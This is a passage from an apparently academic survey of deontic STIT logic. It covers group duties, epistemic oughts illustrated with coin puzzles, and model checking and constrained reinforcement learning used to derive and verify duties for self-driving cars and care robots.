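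### Whether group duties reduce to individual ones

If Whiff has no duty to push, we might still hope to explain the pair's duty by a more complicated statement about Whiff and Poof as individuals. But in a talk abstract published by Responsible Intelligent Systems (2018), Tamminga says that some sentences about collective duties are not equivalent to any sentence about possibilities, individual actions and individual duties.

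A simple example shows how such a proof can work. Two people each set a switch to up or down. In one building the lights come on only if the switches match, and in another they always come on. Only light matters, so neither person has a dominated act in either building. Suppose one person chooses up and the other chooses down. The pair has failed in its duty in the first building but not in the second. Leaving the lights aside, however, the facts about what each person did, could have done and was permitted to do with the switches are the same in both buildings, so no statement built from those facts can mean "the pair did what it ought to do".

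Tamminga, Duijf and Van De Putte (2020), in *Expressivity results for deontic logics of collective agency*, compare twenty-seven formal languages for describing what individuals and groups do and ought to do, and classify them by what they can express. They also proved that, for any group of two or more, no statement in the language about individuals is equivalent to the statement that the group performs an undominated joint act. This remains true even if we assume a background law, as long as the law is consistent and can be stated in the individual language. The proof starts with a situation in which the law holds, gives each agent two copies of every act, and changes the value of results in which the group's members choose different copies. These changes alter whether the group performs an undominated joint act, but not whether any individual statement is true.

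The theorem assumes finitely many agents and acts, independent choices and a shared division of results into ideal and not ideal. It also depends on a limited vocabulary. The individual language has terms for each person's acts and for which of them are undominated, but no term that always means "this result is ideal". Such a term would make it easy to say whether the pair with the switches had done its duty. The three logicians acknowledge that a richer individual language might succeed. The theorem shows that we cannot recover group duties from a list of individual duties, but it doesn't show that groups are anything over and above their members, because we work out a group's duties using only the acts open to each person and the values of the results.

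### What each agent controls

A defender of the dominance ought can accept all of this and still deny that Whiff and Poof are a counterexample. Whiff controls only one button, and because agents choose independently in Horty's theory, nothing Whiff does can make Poof push. If only one of them pushes, it would be unfair to blame Whiff for the 0, whether or not Whiff was the one who pushed. Tamminga and Hindriks likewise say that if Angela must act alone, she does the best she can whether she swims or takes the boat.

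One attempt to make individuals answerable for joint results gives each of them a share of the credit. Regan, who attributes this idea to Peter Singer and others, argues against it with two cases. In each, a hundred people can join a project that succeeds if at least sixty take part, and anyone who doesn't join can do one unit of good alone.

- The project is worth 110 units and ninety-nine people have joined. The last person would get credit for 1.1 units by joining, so she ought to join, although the project doesn't need her and she gives up a useful unit.
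- The project is worth 50 units and fifty-nine people have joined. The next person would get credit for about 0.83 units, so she ought to stay out, although joining would secure all 50.

Sharing credit wouldn't solve the Whiff and Poof case either. If neither pushes, they share credit for 6, and if only one pushed, there would be no credit to share. So it seems better to judge people by the difference they can make.

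Hayward argues in *Doing Our “Best”?* that this standard is incomplete, because what one person can achieve depends on what other reasonable people decide. He imagines Henry, a graduate who wants to improve the world. An advice group tells Henry that political reform would do enormous good but is unlikely to succeed, so he should earn money and donate it to charity. Henry then realizes that the group has given the same advice to many people like him. Reform is unlikely mainly because they are all following this advice, and together they might well have succeeded.

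Henry's choice resembles Whiff's. Politics is better if enough others join, and charity is better otherwise. Neither option dominates, so the dominance ought permits both and, unlike the advice group, doesn't push Henry towards charity. But it also permits every graduate to choose charity, even if they would do much more good together in politics.

The defender's reply works well for blaming or excusing a single person, but less well for choosing a rule that many people will follow. An adviser whom both Whiff and Poof will obey can say "push" or "do as you like". Saying "push" guarantees 10, while "do as you like" may lead to 0, 6 or 10, so the adviser ought to say "push", even under Horty's individual rule. Henry considers blaming the advice group on these grounds but decides that this misses the point, since he and his friends could have worked out the same thing themselves. They could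 have, but each would still need to know that the others had done so and would act on it. Until Henry knows that, he has no duty to choose politics under the dominance ought.

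## Duties when the agent does not know which act is which

Henry doesn't know what the other graduates will choose. An agent can also be ignorant of something that has already happened. Suppose Omar decides at six o'clock whether to water the badly drained bed, and Nora decides at seven, when it is too dark to see whether the soil is wet:

| | Omar watered at six | Omar stayed home at six |
|---|---|---|
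| Nora waters with care | 6 | 10 |
| Nora stays home | 10 | 0 |

The numbers are the same as when the two neighbours chose at the same moment, when Nora was free to water or stay home. But Omar has now chosen an hour before her, so his choice is in the past and, like the miners' location, is not a state in Horty's sense. Nora is at one of two moments in the branching tree, each with a single state. If Omar has watered, Horty's rule requires her to stay home, and if he hasn't, it requires her to water. She therefore has a strict duty, but she can't tell which act it requires.

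We have some reason to treat the two cases differently. While Omar is still choosing, there may be no fact about his move for anyone to report. Once he has chosen, a neighbour who watched the garden could tell Nora which act is best, and Horty's rule selects the same act. The rule is therefore a reasonable standard for advice from someone who saw what happened, but it doesn't help Nora, who doesn't know whether watering would save the seedlings or drown some of them.

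### A coin under a cup

Horty and the philosopher Eric Pacuit devised three puzzles about this kind of ignorance, which Ramírez Abarca and Broersen retell. Someone has already put a coin on a table and covered it. A player can bet that it lies heads up, bet that it lies tails up, or refrain. A correct bet wins 10 and a wrong bet wins nothing. The prize for refraining, r, differs between the puzzles:

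| | Coin lies heads up | Coin lies tails up |
|---|---|---|
| Bet heads | 10 | 0 |
| Bet tails | 0 | 10 |
| Refrain | r | r |

Suppose refraining wins 10. If the coin lies heads up, betting heads and refraining both yield 10, so both are undominated and the player has no duty to refrain. The same is true of betting tails and refraining if the coin lies tails up. Yet betting would be foolish, because a bet can't win more than refraining and may win nothing. Refraining therefore dominates both bets when the acts are compared across both positions of the coin. Horty's rule doesn't give this result, because it compares them only in the coin's actual position.

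Now suppose refraining wins 5. Whichever side of the coin is up, betting on that side is the only undominated act, so the player ought to gamble. She can work this out without lifting the cup, so she knows that she ought to gamble, even though she would be giving up a certain 5 for a bet she might lose. The miners' case has the same structure, with 9 in place of 5. Under Horty's rule, the rescuers know that they ought to block a shaft, although that may drown all ten miners.

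Finally, suppose refraining wins nothing. The winning bet is then the only undominated act, whichever way the coin lies. So the player knows that she ought to make the winning bet, but she doesn't know which bet that is.

### Being able to win and knowing how

In the last puzzle, the player can win only in the sense that anyone can open a stranger's safe, since one of the possible combinations will work. Horty's ought implies this kind of ability, but not the stronger kind that requires an act she knows will win.

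We could conclude that the player has no duty to win, or that she has one and a good excuse for failing. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen say that doctors ought to stop a patient's bleeding, but that we should excuse doctors who don't know how. An excuse still gives the player no guidance, because "win" is not an instruction she can follow. To guide her, we need a second kind of duty, which depends on what the agent knows.

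### Action types

As with the thief's decisions, the branching tree does not mark betting heads on a heads-up coin and betting heads on a tails-up coin as the same move. So Horty and Pacuit give each act a label, called an action type, such as "bet heads", "bet tails" or "refrain". The particular acts with a given label are the tokens of that type.

Horty then uses types to define what an agent ought to do given what she knows:

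1. Moments that the agent can't tell apart must offer the same types.
2. One type is at least as good as another if, at every moment she can't tell apart from the actual one, every history that results from the first is worth at least as much as every history that results from the second.
3. One type dominates another if it is at least as good and the reverse is not true.
4. With finitely many types, the agent ought to see to it that A when every undominated type guarantees A at all of those moments.

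For the three puzzles, this gives:

| Prize for refraining | Horty's original rule | Rule based on types |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No duty to refrain | Ought to refrain |
| 5 | Ought to gamble | No duty either way |
| 0 | Ought to win | Ought to gamble, but no duty to win |

In the last row, each bet dominates refraining, so the player ought to place one. She knows she has this duty, and she can knowingly fulfil it by betting on either side.

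Like dominance reasoning generally, the new rule often imposes no duty. The middle row stays the same for any prize above 0 and below 10, so the player has no duty to refrain even when refraining wins 9.99. The rescuers no longer have a duty to block a shaft, but they have no duty to leave both open either. Nora may water the bed or stay home, just as she could when Omar chose at the same time.

Horty's ranking of types also eliminates some duties unrelated to ignorance of the past. It compares all the results of one type with all the results of another, without treating each combination of other agents' simultaneous moves as a separate case. The student whose examiner may be hard or easy therefore no longer has a duty to study.

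### Situations the agent cannot tell apart

Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, solve the same puzzles without labels. They model the player as unable to tell situations apart, rather than moments, as in Horty and Pacuit's models. A situation is a moment together with one of the histories through it. Since a history includes what the player does, a situation specifies which bet she places.

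The player knows whether she is betting heads, betting tails or refraining, but not which way the coin lies. The three acts and two positions of the coin make six situations, which fall into three pairs, one for each act. She can't tell the two situations in a pair apart. For example, she can't tell betting heads on a heads-up coin from betting heads on a tails-up coin.

To evaluate an act, we take each moment the agent can't rule out and collect the histories there that she can't tell apart from those in the act. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca call each such collection an epistemic cluster. If the coin lies heads up, betting heads has a cluster worth 10 at the actual moment and a cluster worth 0 at the moment where the coin lies tails up. One act is subjectively at least as good as another if, at every moment the agent can't rule out, each history in the first act's cluster is worth at least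 as much as each history in the second's. The agent subjectively ought to see to whatever all the subjectively undominated acts guarantee across all their clusters. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca keep Horty's original ought alongside this one as the objective ought.

The verdicts on the puzzles match those reached using action types. In the last puzzle, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen mistakenly list refraining among the subjectively undominated acts, although either bet dominates it by their own definition. The mistake doesn't affect their conclusion that the player has no subjective duty to win, but it hides her duty to gamble.

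Their fuller paper of 2019 also restores the state-by-state comparison, so the student keeps the duty to study. It places two conditions on knowledge:

- An agent can't know more than her own act guarantees. Nora, for example, can't know what Omar is choosing at the same moment.
- If an agent can't tell two moments apart, everything that could happen at one has a counterpart at the other that she couldn't tell from it. Together with the first condition, this gives her corresponding acts at both moments.

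Under these conditions, an agent who subjectively ought to see to something always knows that she ought to, and she can perform an act by which she would knowingly see to it. So the subjective ought, unlike the objective ought, implies this stronger kind of "can".

### How different the solutions are

We can turn a model with act types into one without them. Two situations count as indistinguishable if the agent can't tell their moments apart and she performs the same type of act in both. The cluster of "bet heads" at another moment is then the act labelled "bet heads" there. If both rules also treat simultaneous moves the same way, they give the same duties.

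Ramírez Abarca and Broersen prefer to do without types partly because of how Horty and Pacuit model knowledge. Horty and Pacuit treat ignorance as a relation between whole moments, so the ordinary operator for "the agent knows" covers only what is already settled. In that sense, a player who is betting heads doesn't know that she is betting heads, so they need a second operator for what she knows in acting. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen can express this knowledge with the ordinary operator. They can also describe someone who doesn't know which bet she is placing, perhaps because the buttons have lost their labels.

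Their other reason is that they want a finite list of axioms, so that theorem-proving software can help test the ethical behaviour of AI systems. They argue that no finite list can express the requirement that indistinguishable moments offer the same types, unless perhaps the language names the types. These are good reasons for a logician to prefer their version, but they don't change what the player ought to do.

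Both solutions require us to work out which acts look the same to the agent before we apply the rule, and the decision table doesn't contain that information. Suppose we labelled the player's acts "bet on the side facing up", "bet on the other side" and "refrain". All three types would be available in both positions, and the first would always win. The rule would then give her a duty to win, which would be absurd because she can't carry out the first type without seeing the coin. But the formal conditions on types don't exclude these labels. Without types, we could make the same mistake by pairing the wrong situations.

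Both solutions also assume that the agent knows which acts are open to her. If Nora doesn't know whether the garden gate is locked, she may be able to water the bed at one moment and not at another that looks the same to her. We can often avoid this problem by describing her act as trying the gate, which she can do either way. Whether she ought to water the bed then becomes a question about what she should try.

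### Whether the two duties can conflict

Neither duty implies the other. If refraining wins 10, the player has a subjective but not an objective duty to refrain. If refraining wins nothing, she has an objective but not a subjective duty to win.

With finitely many acts and the same values for both kinds of duty, though, the two kinds can't contradict each other. Some act is undominated at the actual moment. If another act subjectively dominates it, that other act is at least as good at the actual moment, so it is undominated there too. Repeatedly moving to a subjectively dominating act therefore leads to one that is undominated in both senses, and this act fulfils every duty of both kinds. If refraining wins 5, this act is the winning bet, though the player can't identify it.

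Once duties depend on degrees of belief, they can conflict with objective duties. In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, the anesthesiologist has a belief-based duty to give the anesthetic and an objective duty to withhold it.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's axioms don't guarantee the harmony either. Their proof that the axioms are complete, meaning that every valid principle follows from them, lets each kind of duty use its own values for histories, so one duty can require what the other forbids. They admit that this device has no philosophical basis. Software that reasons about both duties with shared values would need an added principle that rules out such contradictions.

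### What an overseer needs to know

An observer can check the objective duty by lifting the cup. If refraining wins 5 and the coin lies tails up, a player who bet heads failed in that duty. But she could have fulfilled it only by luck, so the failure is no reason to blame her. The duty also doesn't help anyone predict her choice, because a player who wants to fulfil it may bet on either side.

The player can follow the subjective duty, but an observer can no longer check whether she did from the table, the coin and the bet alone, and must also find out whether she looked under the cup. Suppose refraining wins 10, the coin lies heads up, and the player bets heads and wins. If she hadn't looked, she failed in her duty to refrain, but if she had, betting heads and refraining were both permitted.

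He also can't avoid misjudging her by assuming she knew only what he is certain she knew. Learning that the coin lies heads up removes her duty to refrain if refraining wins 10, but gives her a duty to bet heads if refraining wins 5. Underestimating her knowledge can therefore make her look guilty when she is innocent, or the reverse.

In the first version of the anesthetic case, if the anesthesiologist doesn't know whether the patient has eaten, neither act dominates, so she has no subjective duty either way. If she knows that the patient has eaten, she ought to withhold the drug. An investigator who applies this rule has to establish what she knew, which the chart may show, but doesn't have to establish whether she was 60% or 90% confident.

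A record of the information that reached an agent can still overstate what she knew, because agents in these logics know everything that follows from what they know. For example, one page of a chart may give the time of a patient's last meal and another the time of admission. In these logics, a doctor who knows both times also knows how long the patient had gone without food before admission, but a tired doctor may not have made the connection.

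The subjective duty also gives an agent no reason to find out more. Suppose the player can lift the cup before she bets. Looking doesn't dominate not looking, because she could look and still bet on the wrong side, or bet blindly and win. So neither the objective nor the subjective rule requires her to look. If refraining wins 5, she can avoid a subjective duty to bet on the right side by not looking. An overseer who wants her to look must require it separately.

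## Checking dominance-based duties in a self-driving car

To judge Nora by Horty's rule, an overseer has to find out what she values. A self-driving car is easier to inspect because its designers write its values into the software as numbers. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, use such numbers to work out a car's duties automatically. Their program is the first model checker for Horty's logic. A model checker determines whether a precisely worded statement is true of a simplified model of a system.

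### The algorithm

The model is a network of positions, such as "passing the entry" and "on the highway", with arrows between them. Each arrow is labeled with an act and a weight, a number for how good that step is. Several arrows leaving one position can have the same act, because the car doesn't control everything that happens next. An infinite path along the arrows is a history, and a formula computes the history's value from its weights. The formula may add up the weights, counting later steps for less, or take the smallest one. For example, if each weight is the time left before a collision, the smallest weight measures how close the car came to colliding.

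To determine whether the car ought to see to it that A, the program takes three steps:

1. For each act open to the car now, it finds the highest and lowest values of the histories that begin with that act.
2. It discards every act whose highest value is below the lowest value of some other act.
3. It tests whether A is true on every history that begins with one of the remaining acts. If so, the car has the duty.

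Suppose the values are closest calls in seconds. Braking gives values from 4 to 9, keeping the same speed gives 2 to 6, and changing lanes gives 1 to 3. The worst result of braking is better than the best result of changing lanes, so the program discards changing lanes. It keeps the other two acts because their ranges overlap, so the car has no duty to brake. If both acts guarantee that the car stays in its lane for the next second, the car ought to see to it that it does.

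The histories never end, but the network is finite, so the program can find their highest and lowest values. When a history's value is its smallest weight, the program only needs to check paths that enter a single loop and repeat it forever. When the value is a sum, the program uses value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly improves an estimate of the best total available from each position. The running time grows linearly with the size of the network, but in the worst case it doubles with each symbol added to A.

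*Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) reports that for some logics with several agents, no program can decide in every case whether a statement is consistent. Checking one statement against one finite network avoids that problem.

A positive result shows only that the car has a duty. The duty follows from the weights, and the car still breaks it if its controller picks an act that does not guarantee A. In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, the 2020 forerunner of this work, the system designer gives the car the right duties, and a control engineer then builds a controller that meets them.

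### Ranges instead of columns

The second step of the algorithm departs from Horty's rule, because it ignores which results belong to the same moves by other drivers. Suppose another car may brake or keep its speed:

| | Other car brakes | Other car keeps its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Act K | 1 | 5 |
| Act L | 2 | 6 |

L is better in both columns, so it strictly dominates K. But the program uses only each act's range, which is 1 to 5 for K and 2 to 6 for L. These ranges overlap, so it keeps both acts. If L guarantees a safe gap and K does not, the car has a duty under Horty's rule to keep a safe gap, but the program does not find that duty.

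The program also misses duties that depend on a tie. In the kid-friendly version of the Gambler, the worst result of gambling only equals the best result of declining, so the program keeps both acts and finds no duty to gamble.

*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* includes a proof that the second step finds the right acts. The proof assumes that one act is at least as good as another exactly when its lowest value is at least as high as the other's highest value. This is correct if there is only one state, with all the uncertainty inside it, but not if other drivers' moves are treated as separate states.

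These errors can make the program miss a duty that the car has under Horty's rule, but they never make it find one that the car lacks. If every result of one act is worse than every result of another, the first act is also worse in every column, so the program never discards an act that Horty's rule would keep.

To find the missing duties, the program would have to compute a separate range for each combination of the other drivers' moves. With ten other cars and three possible moves each, there are 59,049 combinations.

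The car's own later choices also widen the ranges. Suppose each later step is worth between 0 and 1, and each step counts for 10% less than the one before. The later steps can then add between 0 and 9 in total. If both extremes are possible after either act, the program discards not yielding only if yielding is worth over 9 more at the first step. This is true even if the car is certain to drive well later.

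### Results on the highway

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the program on a controller that Alain Girault had published in 2004. It steers a car onto a highway, along it and off again. If every car uses it, none collide, though some may have to give up on entering. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's model also allows for cars that don't use it. The model has an arrow to a collision from almost every position, because a reckless driver could hit the car there. The exception is "do not enter", where the car has safely abandoned the attempt.

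The model passes three ordinary tests. The car can get onto the highway, it can reach the exit lane within four steps, and it has at least one future without a collision.

But outside "do not enter", the car has no duty to see to it that it never collides. Another driver can always cause a crash, so none of the car's acts guarantees that it will never collide. For the same reason, the car has no duty to avoid a collision on the next step.

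More surprisingly, the car has no duty to avoid all collisions, even on the condition that it never collides. In this logic, a condition only limits which histories we use to rank the acts. The best-ranked acts must still guarantee the result on all their histories, including those where the condition fails. If we ignored the histories with collisions both when ranking the acts and when checking their results, the duty would hold for any car, however it drove.

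Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that avoiding collisions is a task for the drivers as a group, since two drivers can guarantee it only together. That is true, but it doesn't much help someone who has to approve one car. Like McNamara's driver, the car lacks a duty that nearly everyone thinks it has, because someone else might act recklessly.

They then changed the model so that the car can merge politely, after which it always yields, or impolitely, after which it may refuse to yield. They also added a second driver, who avoids collisions unless determined to be aggressive. Only one arrow still leads to a collision, and it applies when the car refuses to yield and the other driver is aggressive.

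From the start, the car still has no duty never to collide. At the position just before the possible collision, however, it now has a duty not to collide on the next step. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas produced this duty by giving yielding a heavy weight, so that it is the only undominated act there. When they changed the weights so that refusing to yield was also undominated, the duty disappeared. These are the results for a car passing the entry:

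| | Original model | Changed model, yielding weighted heavily | Changed model, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty not to collide on the next step | no | yes | no |
| Permission not to wait deliberately for the right of way | yes, but trivially | no | yes |
| Permission to deliberately avoid waiting | no | no | yes |

The first permission is trivial in the original model because the car waits on every history from that position. Since it has no alternative, its waiting never counts as deliberate. The second permits what Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call aggressive driving. With the new weights, a car that pushes in and causes a crash has broken no duty.

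The duty not to collide depends on the assumptions about the other driver as well as on the weights. If a drunk driver could hit the car even when it yields, the duty would disappear again, however heavily the designers weighted yielding.

Defensive driving also had a drawback. Suppose the car is an ambulance that sometimes has to leave the highway early. In the original model, it is permitted to reach the exit within four steps. In the changed model, weights that favour polite cruising can remove that permission, even though the exit is close enough.

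### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also applied the logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules from Mobileye, a division of Intel. Mobileye proposed that no accidents would happen if every car followed them. Under these rules, a car should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or take the right of way without being given it. It should be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. But it need not wait forever for a perfect gap before changing lanes. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left out the rules about visibility and avoiding accidents because they found them too vague to formalize.

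Even "do not hit someone from behind" has two readings. On the stronger one, the car ought to see to it that no such collision happens. This duty lapses if a collision becomes unavoidable, although the 2020 paper treated it as still in force when the car could not meet it. On the weaker reading, the car ought to see to it that it does not deliberately ensure a collision. This duty still holds when a collision is unavoidable, since nobody can deliberately ensure what is going to happen anyway.

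The weaker duty is easier to build into a controller, but it permits too much. A car that brakes far too late has not ensured a collision if the car in front might still speed away. McNamara raised the same objection using the example of a shooter whose bullet a gust of wind could have blown off course.

The rule about the right of way caused a different problem. Suppose a car ought to see to it that it does not proceed unless everyone else gives way. If it is sliding on a wet road and cannot stop, it can comply only by making everyone else give way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call that unreasonable, so they require instead that a car without the right of way does not proceed. But the same objection applies to their version, because a sliding car could comply only by making sure that it has the right of way.

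Horty's theory already blocks both conclusions. A sliding car that cannot make others give way has neither duty, because none of its acts guarantees the result. The absurd duties arise only if we require the rule to hold at every moment.

If a rule only forbids cars from taking the right of way, they can satisfy it by all stopping forever. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a group duty to give the right of way to someone.

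The 2020 version of the rule on gaps is a duty not to wait deliberately for the right of way when the car is trying to change lanes. The 2021 version only permits the car not to wait, so a cautious car may still wait. The later version fits Mobileye's wording better, since a driver who does not have to wait forever is still free to wait.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's main criticism of the rules concerns accidents between other cars. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a car is responsible only for avoiding collisions that involve itself. Yet a driver who keeps braking for no reason may make the car behind brake too, so that a third car hits the second. In Horty's logic, deliberately not refraining from something is the same as deliberately doing it. So if a car is permitted to deliberately not refrain from bringing about such an accident, it is permitted to bring it about. Shea-Blymyer and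 Abbas conclude that the rules allow cars to facilitate accidents between others.

The criticism seems right, but the proof treats facilitating an accident as ensuring it. Repeated braking rarely ensures an accident, because the drivers behind may still stop in time. A ban on ensuring accidents between other cars would therefore miss most of the driving the criticism concerns.

### Whether duties last

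A car's duties can change at every moment. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of someone who ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow. If she doesn't go today, it seems that she ought to go tomorrow. They looked for general principles of this kind and found that two plausible ones fail:

- If an agent ought to see to it that A is true at the next moment, then at the next moment she ought to see to it that A is true.
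- If an agent ought to see to it that A is eventually true, does not guarantee it now, but could still guarantee it at the next moment, then she still ought to at the next moment.

Both principles can fail when the agent takes a dominated act. Suppose a car ought to take the next exit but gets into the wrong lane. Cutting across traffic may now be worse than continuing to the following exit, in which case the car no longer ought to take the first one.

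Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that the first principle holds if the agent takes an undominated act, and that the second holds if she does so and A cannot be true yet. These results are less useful than they look, because the duties they show to last are ones the agent can no longer break. Once she has taken an undominated act, whatever she ought to see to is settled, and settled facts count as duties in Horty's theory.

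The visit to the sick relative shows why the theory has difficulty here. If she stays home today, she may also stay home tomorrow, so staying home today does not guarantee a visit. So if staying home today is undominated, she has no duty to visit today or tomorrow. If going today is her only undominated act, she ought to go today. Either way, she has no duty to visit on whichever of the two days she chooses, because under the theory her act today cannot settle what she chooses tomorrow.

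Shea-Blymyer and Abbas derive the duty to go tomorrow, but only in models where, if she stays home today and can still visit tomorrow, every undominated act tomorrow guarantees a visit. Requiring this comes close to assuming the conclusion. A designer can build such a model by choosing suitable values, which the logic itself doesn't determine.

The theory does better at producing new duties after an agent breaks an old one. In an example from *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, a car is stuck behind a slower one and can overtake only by entering the oncoming lane. Every history in which it stays in its lane is worth more than every history in which it pulls out, so it ought to stay. If it pulls out anyway, the best remaining histories are those in which it gets back quickly. It then ought to return within two time steps, and this duty follows without a separate rule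 for cars already in the wrong lane.

However, the old duty can disappear. Shea-Blymyer discusses a rule that holiday cottages must have no fence, but that any fence they do have must be white. If it is settled that a cottage has a fence, the ban on fences can no longer hold in Horty's logic. Most people would say that the cottage still breaks the rule and its owner should at least paint the fence white. An overseer who wants a record of broken duties therefore has to keep one separately.

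### What a proved duty tells an overseer

Suppose an overseer has a proof that a car ought not to collide on the next step. He then knows that every undominated act in the model prevents a collision, whatever the other drivers do. If the model is accurate and the controller takes only undominated acts, the overseer can predict that the car won't collide, even if he doesn't know what the car expects the other drivers to do.

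A duty can be proved even when the car could not violate it. At many positions in the changed highway model, the car has a duty never to collide only because no collision is possible from there. To rule out such cases, the overseer can ask whether the car ought to see to it *deliberately* that it never collides. The program confirms this only if some history from the car's position contains a collision.

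A duty may also be unrelated to what the designers cared about. If staying in its lane happens to keep the car's energy use below some limit, the car ought to see to it that its energy use stays below that limit. Proving a duty shows that the best acts have something in common, without showing why they are best.

He learns much less from permissions. In this logic, a car is permitted to see to it that A unless it ought to see to it that A is false. This definition is weaker than Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's explanation of it, which is that the car can ensure A without breaking a duty. Nora is permitted, in this sense, to see to it that ten seedlings survive in the badly drained bed, although neither of her undominated acts guarantees that ten will. Likewise, an ambulance may be permitted to exit early even if it can do so only when other drivers let it through.

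The permission to drive aggressively is more informative because it is a permission to *deliberately* avoid waiting, which holds only if some undominated act guarantees that the car will not wait. The overseer still can't tell whether the car will use the permission. The permission may also result from the program's use of ranges, since the program can miss a duty that would have removed it.

When the program finds that a permission does not hold, though, the car has a duty to the contrary, and the overseer can rely on that duty as he would on any other proved duty.

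### Expected value for agents that learn

Many autonomous systems use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out acts and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The usual model for this, a Markov decision process, gives the probability of reaching each position after each act and the reward for entering it. *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) introduced a logic for such agents called Expected Act Utilitarianism. It derives duties as Horty does but ranks acts by their expected value, assuming that the agent will choose the best act at each later moment.

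In one of their examples, act K is equally likely to lead to 10 or 5, so it is worth 7.5. Act L leads to a further choice between 7 for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of 8 and a 30% chance of 4. The gamble is worth 6.8, so the agent would take the 7, which makes L worth 7. K is worth more, so the agent ought to see to whatever K guarantees. The earlier program would compare a range from 5 to 10 with a range from 4 to 8 and keep both acts.

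The new logic can also describe duties about probabilities. No car can guarantee that it will never collide, but it may be able to keep the probability of a collision below one in a million. A duty to keep the probability that low could hold on a highway where the duty never to collide does not hold.

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) describes a 2024 version of the logic that extends it from single acts to strategies, which specify what to do at each later moment. This should help with the case of the sick relative. Someone who plans to visit tomorrow if she stays home today has a strategy that guarantees a visit, so she can have a duty to visit on one day or the other.

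The drawback is that the designers need probabilities for everything the car does not control. Other drivers no longer have separate columns, and their choices are part of the same uncertainty as a slippery road. An overseer who accepts a proved duty therefore also accepts the designers' estimates of how other people drive. Traffic records can support some of these estimates, but drivers may behave differently once they learn that a certain kind of car always yields.

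Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also built a tool to find duties that designers might not think to check. They imagine a nurse robot whose designer confirms that it ought to help a patient, then learns that it also ought sometimes to speed away afterwards. Listing every duty is impractical because even short statements can yield over 100,000 of them. Most of the duties they generated at random were trivial. One required the agent to keep down the probability of staying inside a wall until it fell off a cliff, although it could never enter the wall.

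Their tool uses the designer's ratings of a few duties to propose more of the kind that interests her. The model checker ensures that the agent has each proposed duty. Four computer science graduate students tried the tool on a small grid with a cliff and a goal. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its proposals 66 for interest on average, compared with about 13 for random duties. This small pilot study did not test whether the duties helped anyone find a fault.

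### Training an agent to meet a duty

Makarova and Abbas train an agent to meet a duty that its designers have chosen. Their example is a home-care robot that earns more reward for finishing its tasks quickly. The person it cares for may expect a shower before breakfast on most days, and medication after breakfast except on fasting days. Designing a single reward that balances speed against all these expectations is hard, so Makarova and Abbas leave the robot's mission reward unchanged and state the expectations as a separate constraint.

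This reverses Horty's theory, in which duties follow from values. To fit the theory, Makarova and Abbas suppose that the constraint reflects a second, hidden reward. But they admit that this is circular if no ordinary reward can express the duty, because we would have to decide which histories are best before assigning the hidden reward, and the duty was meant to determine that. In practice, the agent maximizes reward within a rule that someone else has written, without using dominance.

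A policy specifies which act to take at each position. The training method looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that meet a constraint, such as reaching a goal with a probability of at least 85% without first entering a hazard:

1. Start with any policy that meets the constraint.
2. At each position, calculate how likely the agent is to satisfy the constraint after each available act, assuming that it then follows the current policy.
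3. Among the acts whose probability is high enough, find the one with the highest expected reward, and switch to it if that improves the policy.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

Makarova and Abbas offer a proof that this ends at a policy that meets the constraint and is a local optimum, meaning that no change at a single position could increase the reward without breaking the constraint. Changing several positions together may still produce a better policy. The agent may therefore get less reward at a local optimum than it could have, but it does not break its duty as long as the constraint holds.

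The proof has a gap, however. The method checks the probability separately at each position, while the duty concerns the probability from the start. Suppose a robot must reach its charger with a probability of at least 85%. It gets from the start to a corridor 90% of the time and otherwise falls into a pit. From the corridor, a safe route always leads to the charger, so the overall probability of reaching it is 90%. A more rewarding route leads there 85% of the time. The method allows the robot to switch to this route because 85% is enough when measured from the corridor. But the probability from the start is now 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5%, below the required 85%. To prevent this, the method could recalculate the probability from the start before accepting each change.

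One of Makarova and Abbas's evaluation criteria is whether the final policy satisfies the constraint. They used two small models and found the best policy in each by trying every possibility. In a model with four positions, the method found the best policy for both constraints they tested.

On a harder grid with six positions, the robot had to reach a certain position with a probability of at least 30%. The best policy was worth 78.71, but the method stopped at one worth 26.03, about a third as much. The starting policy, worth 14.64, differed from a best policy at only one position. But the method made a different change first and then found no other change that raised the value further.

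To escape such traps, the method can sometimes pick an allowed act at random, even if it lowers the reward. In one run, the robot had to reach a goal with a probability of at least 85% while avoiding a hazard. A random change lowered the value from 149.71 to 149.53, and a later one raised it to 168.42, the best possible. Makarova and Abbas ran the method 100 times at each of several rates of random choice. At the most successful rate, 40%, it found the best policy in 42 of its 100 runs.

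With unlimited time, an agent choosing at random would eventually find the best policy, but Makarova and Abbas say that this amounts to little more than trying every policy. That is feasible with six positions. With four acts at each of 100 positions, there would be about 10⁶⁰ policies to try.

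## Building controllers whose strategies are never dominated

Engineers can have an algorithm construct a controller instead of checking a finished one or improving one by trial and error. In program synthesis, they write down a goal and the ways the controller's surroundings may behave, and the algorithm looks for a strategy, or complete plan, that meets the goal. It treats everything outside the controller, including people, as one other player, called the environment.

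Engineers often write a controller's goals in linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the robot never enters the kitchen" or "the robot eventually reaches its charger". A version called LTLf covers tasks that end. They usually look for a winning strategy, which meets the goal however the environment behaves. Like maximin, this standard depends only on a strategy's worst result.

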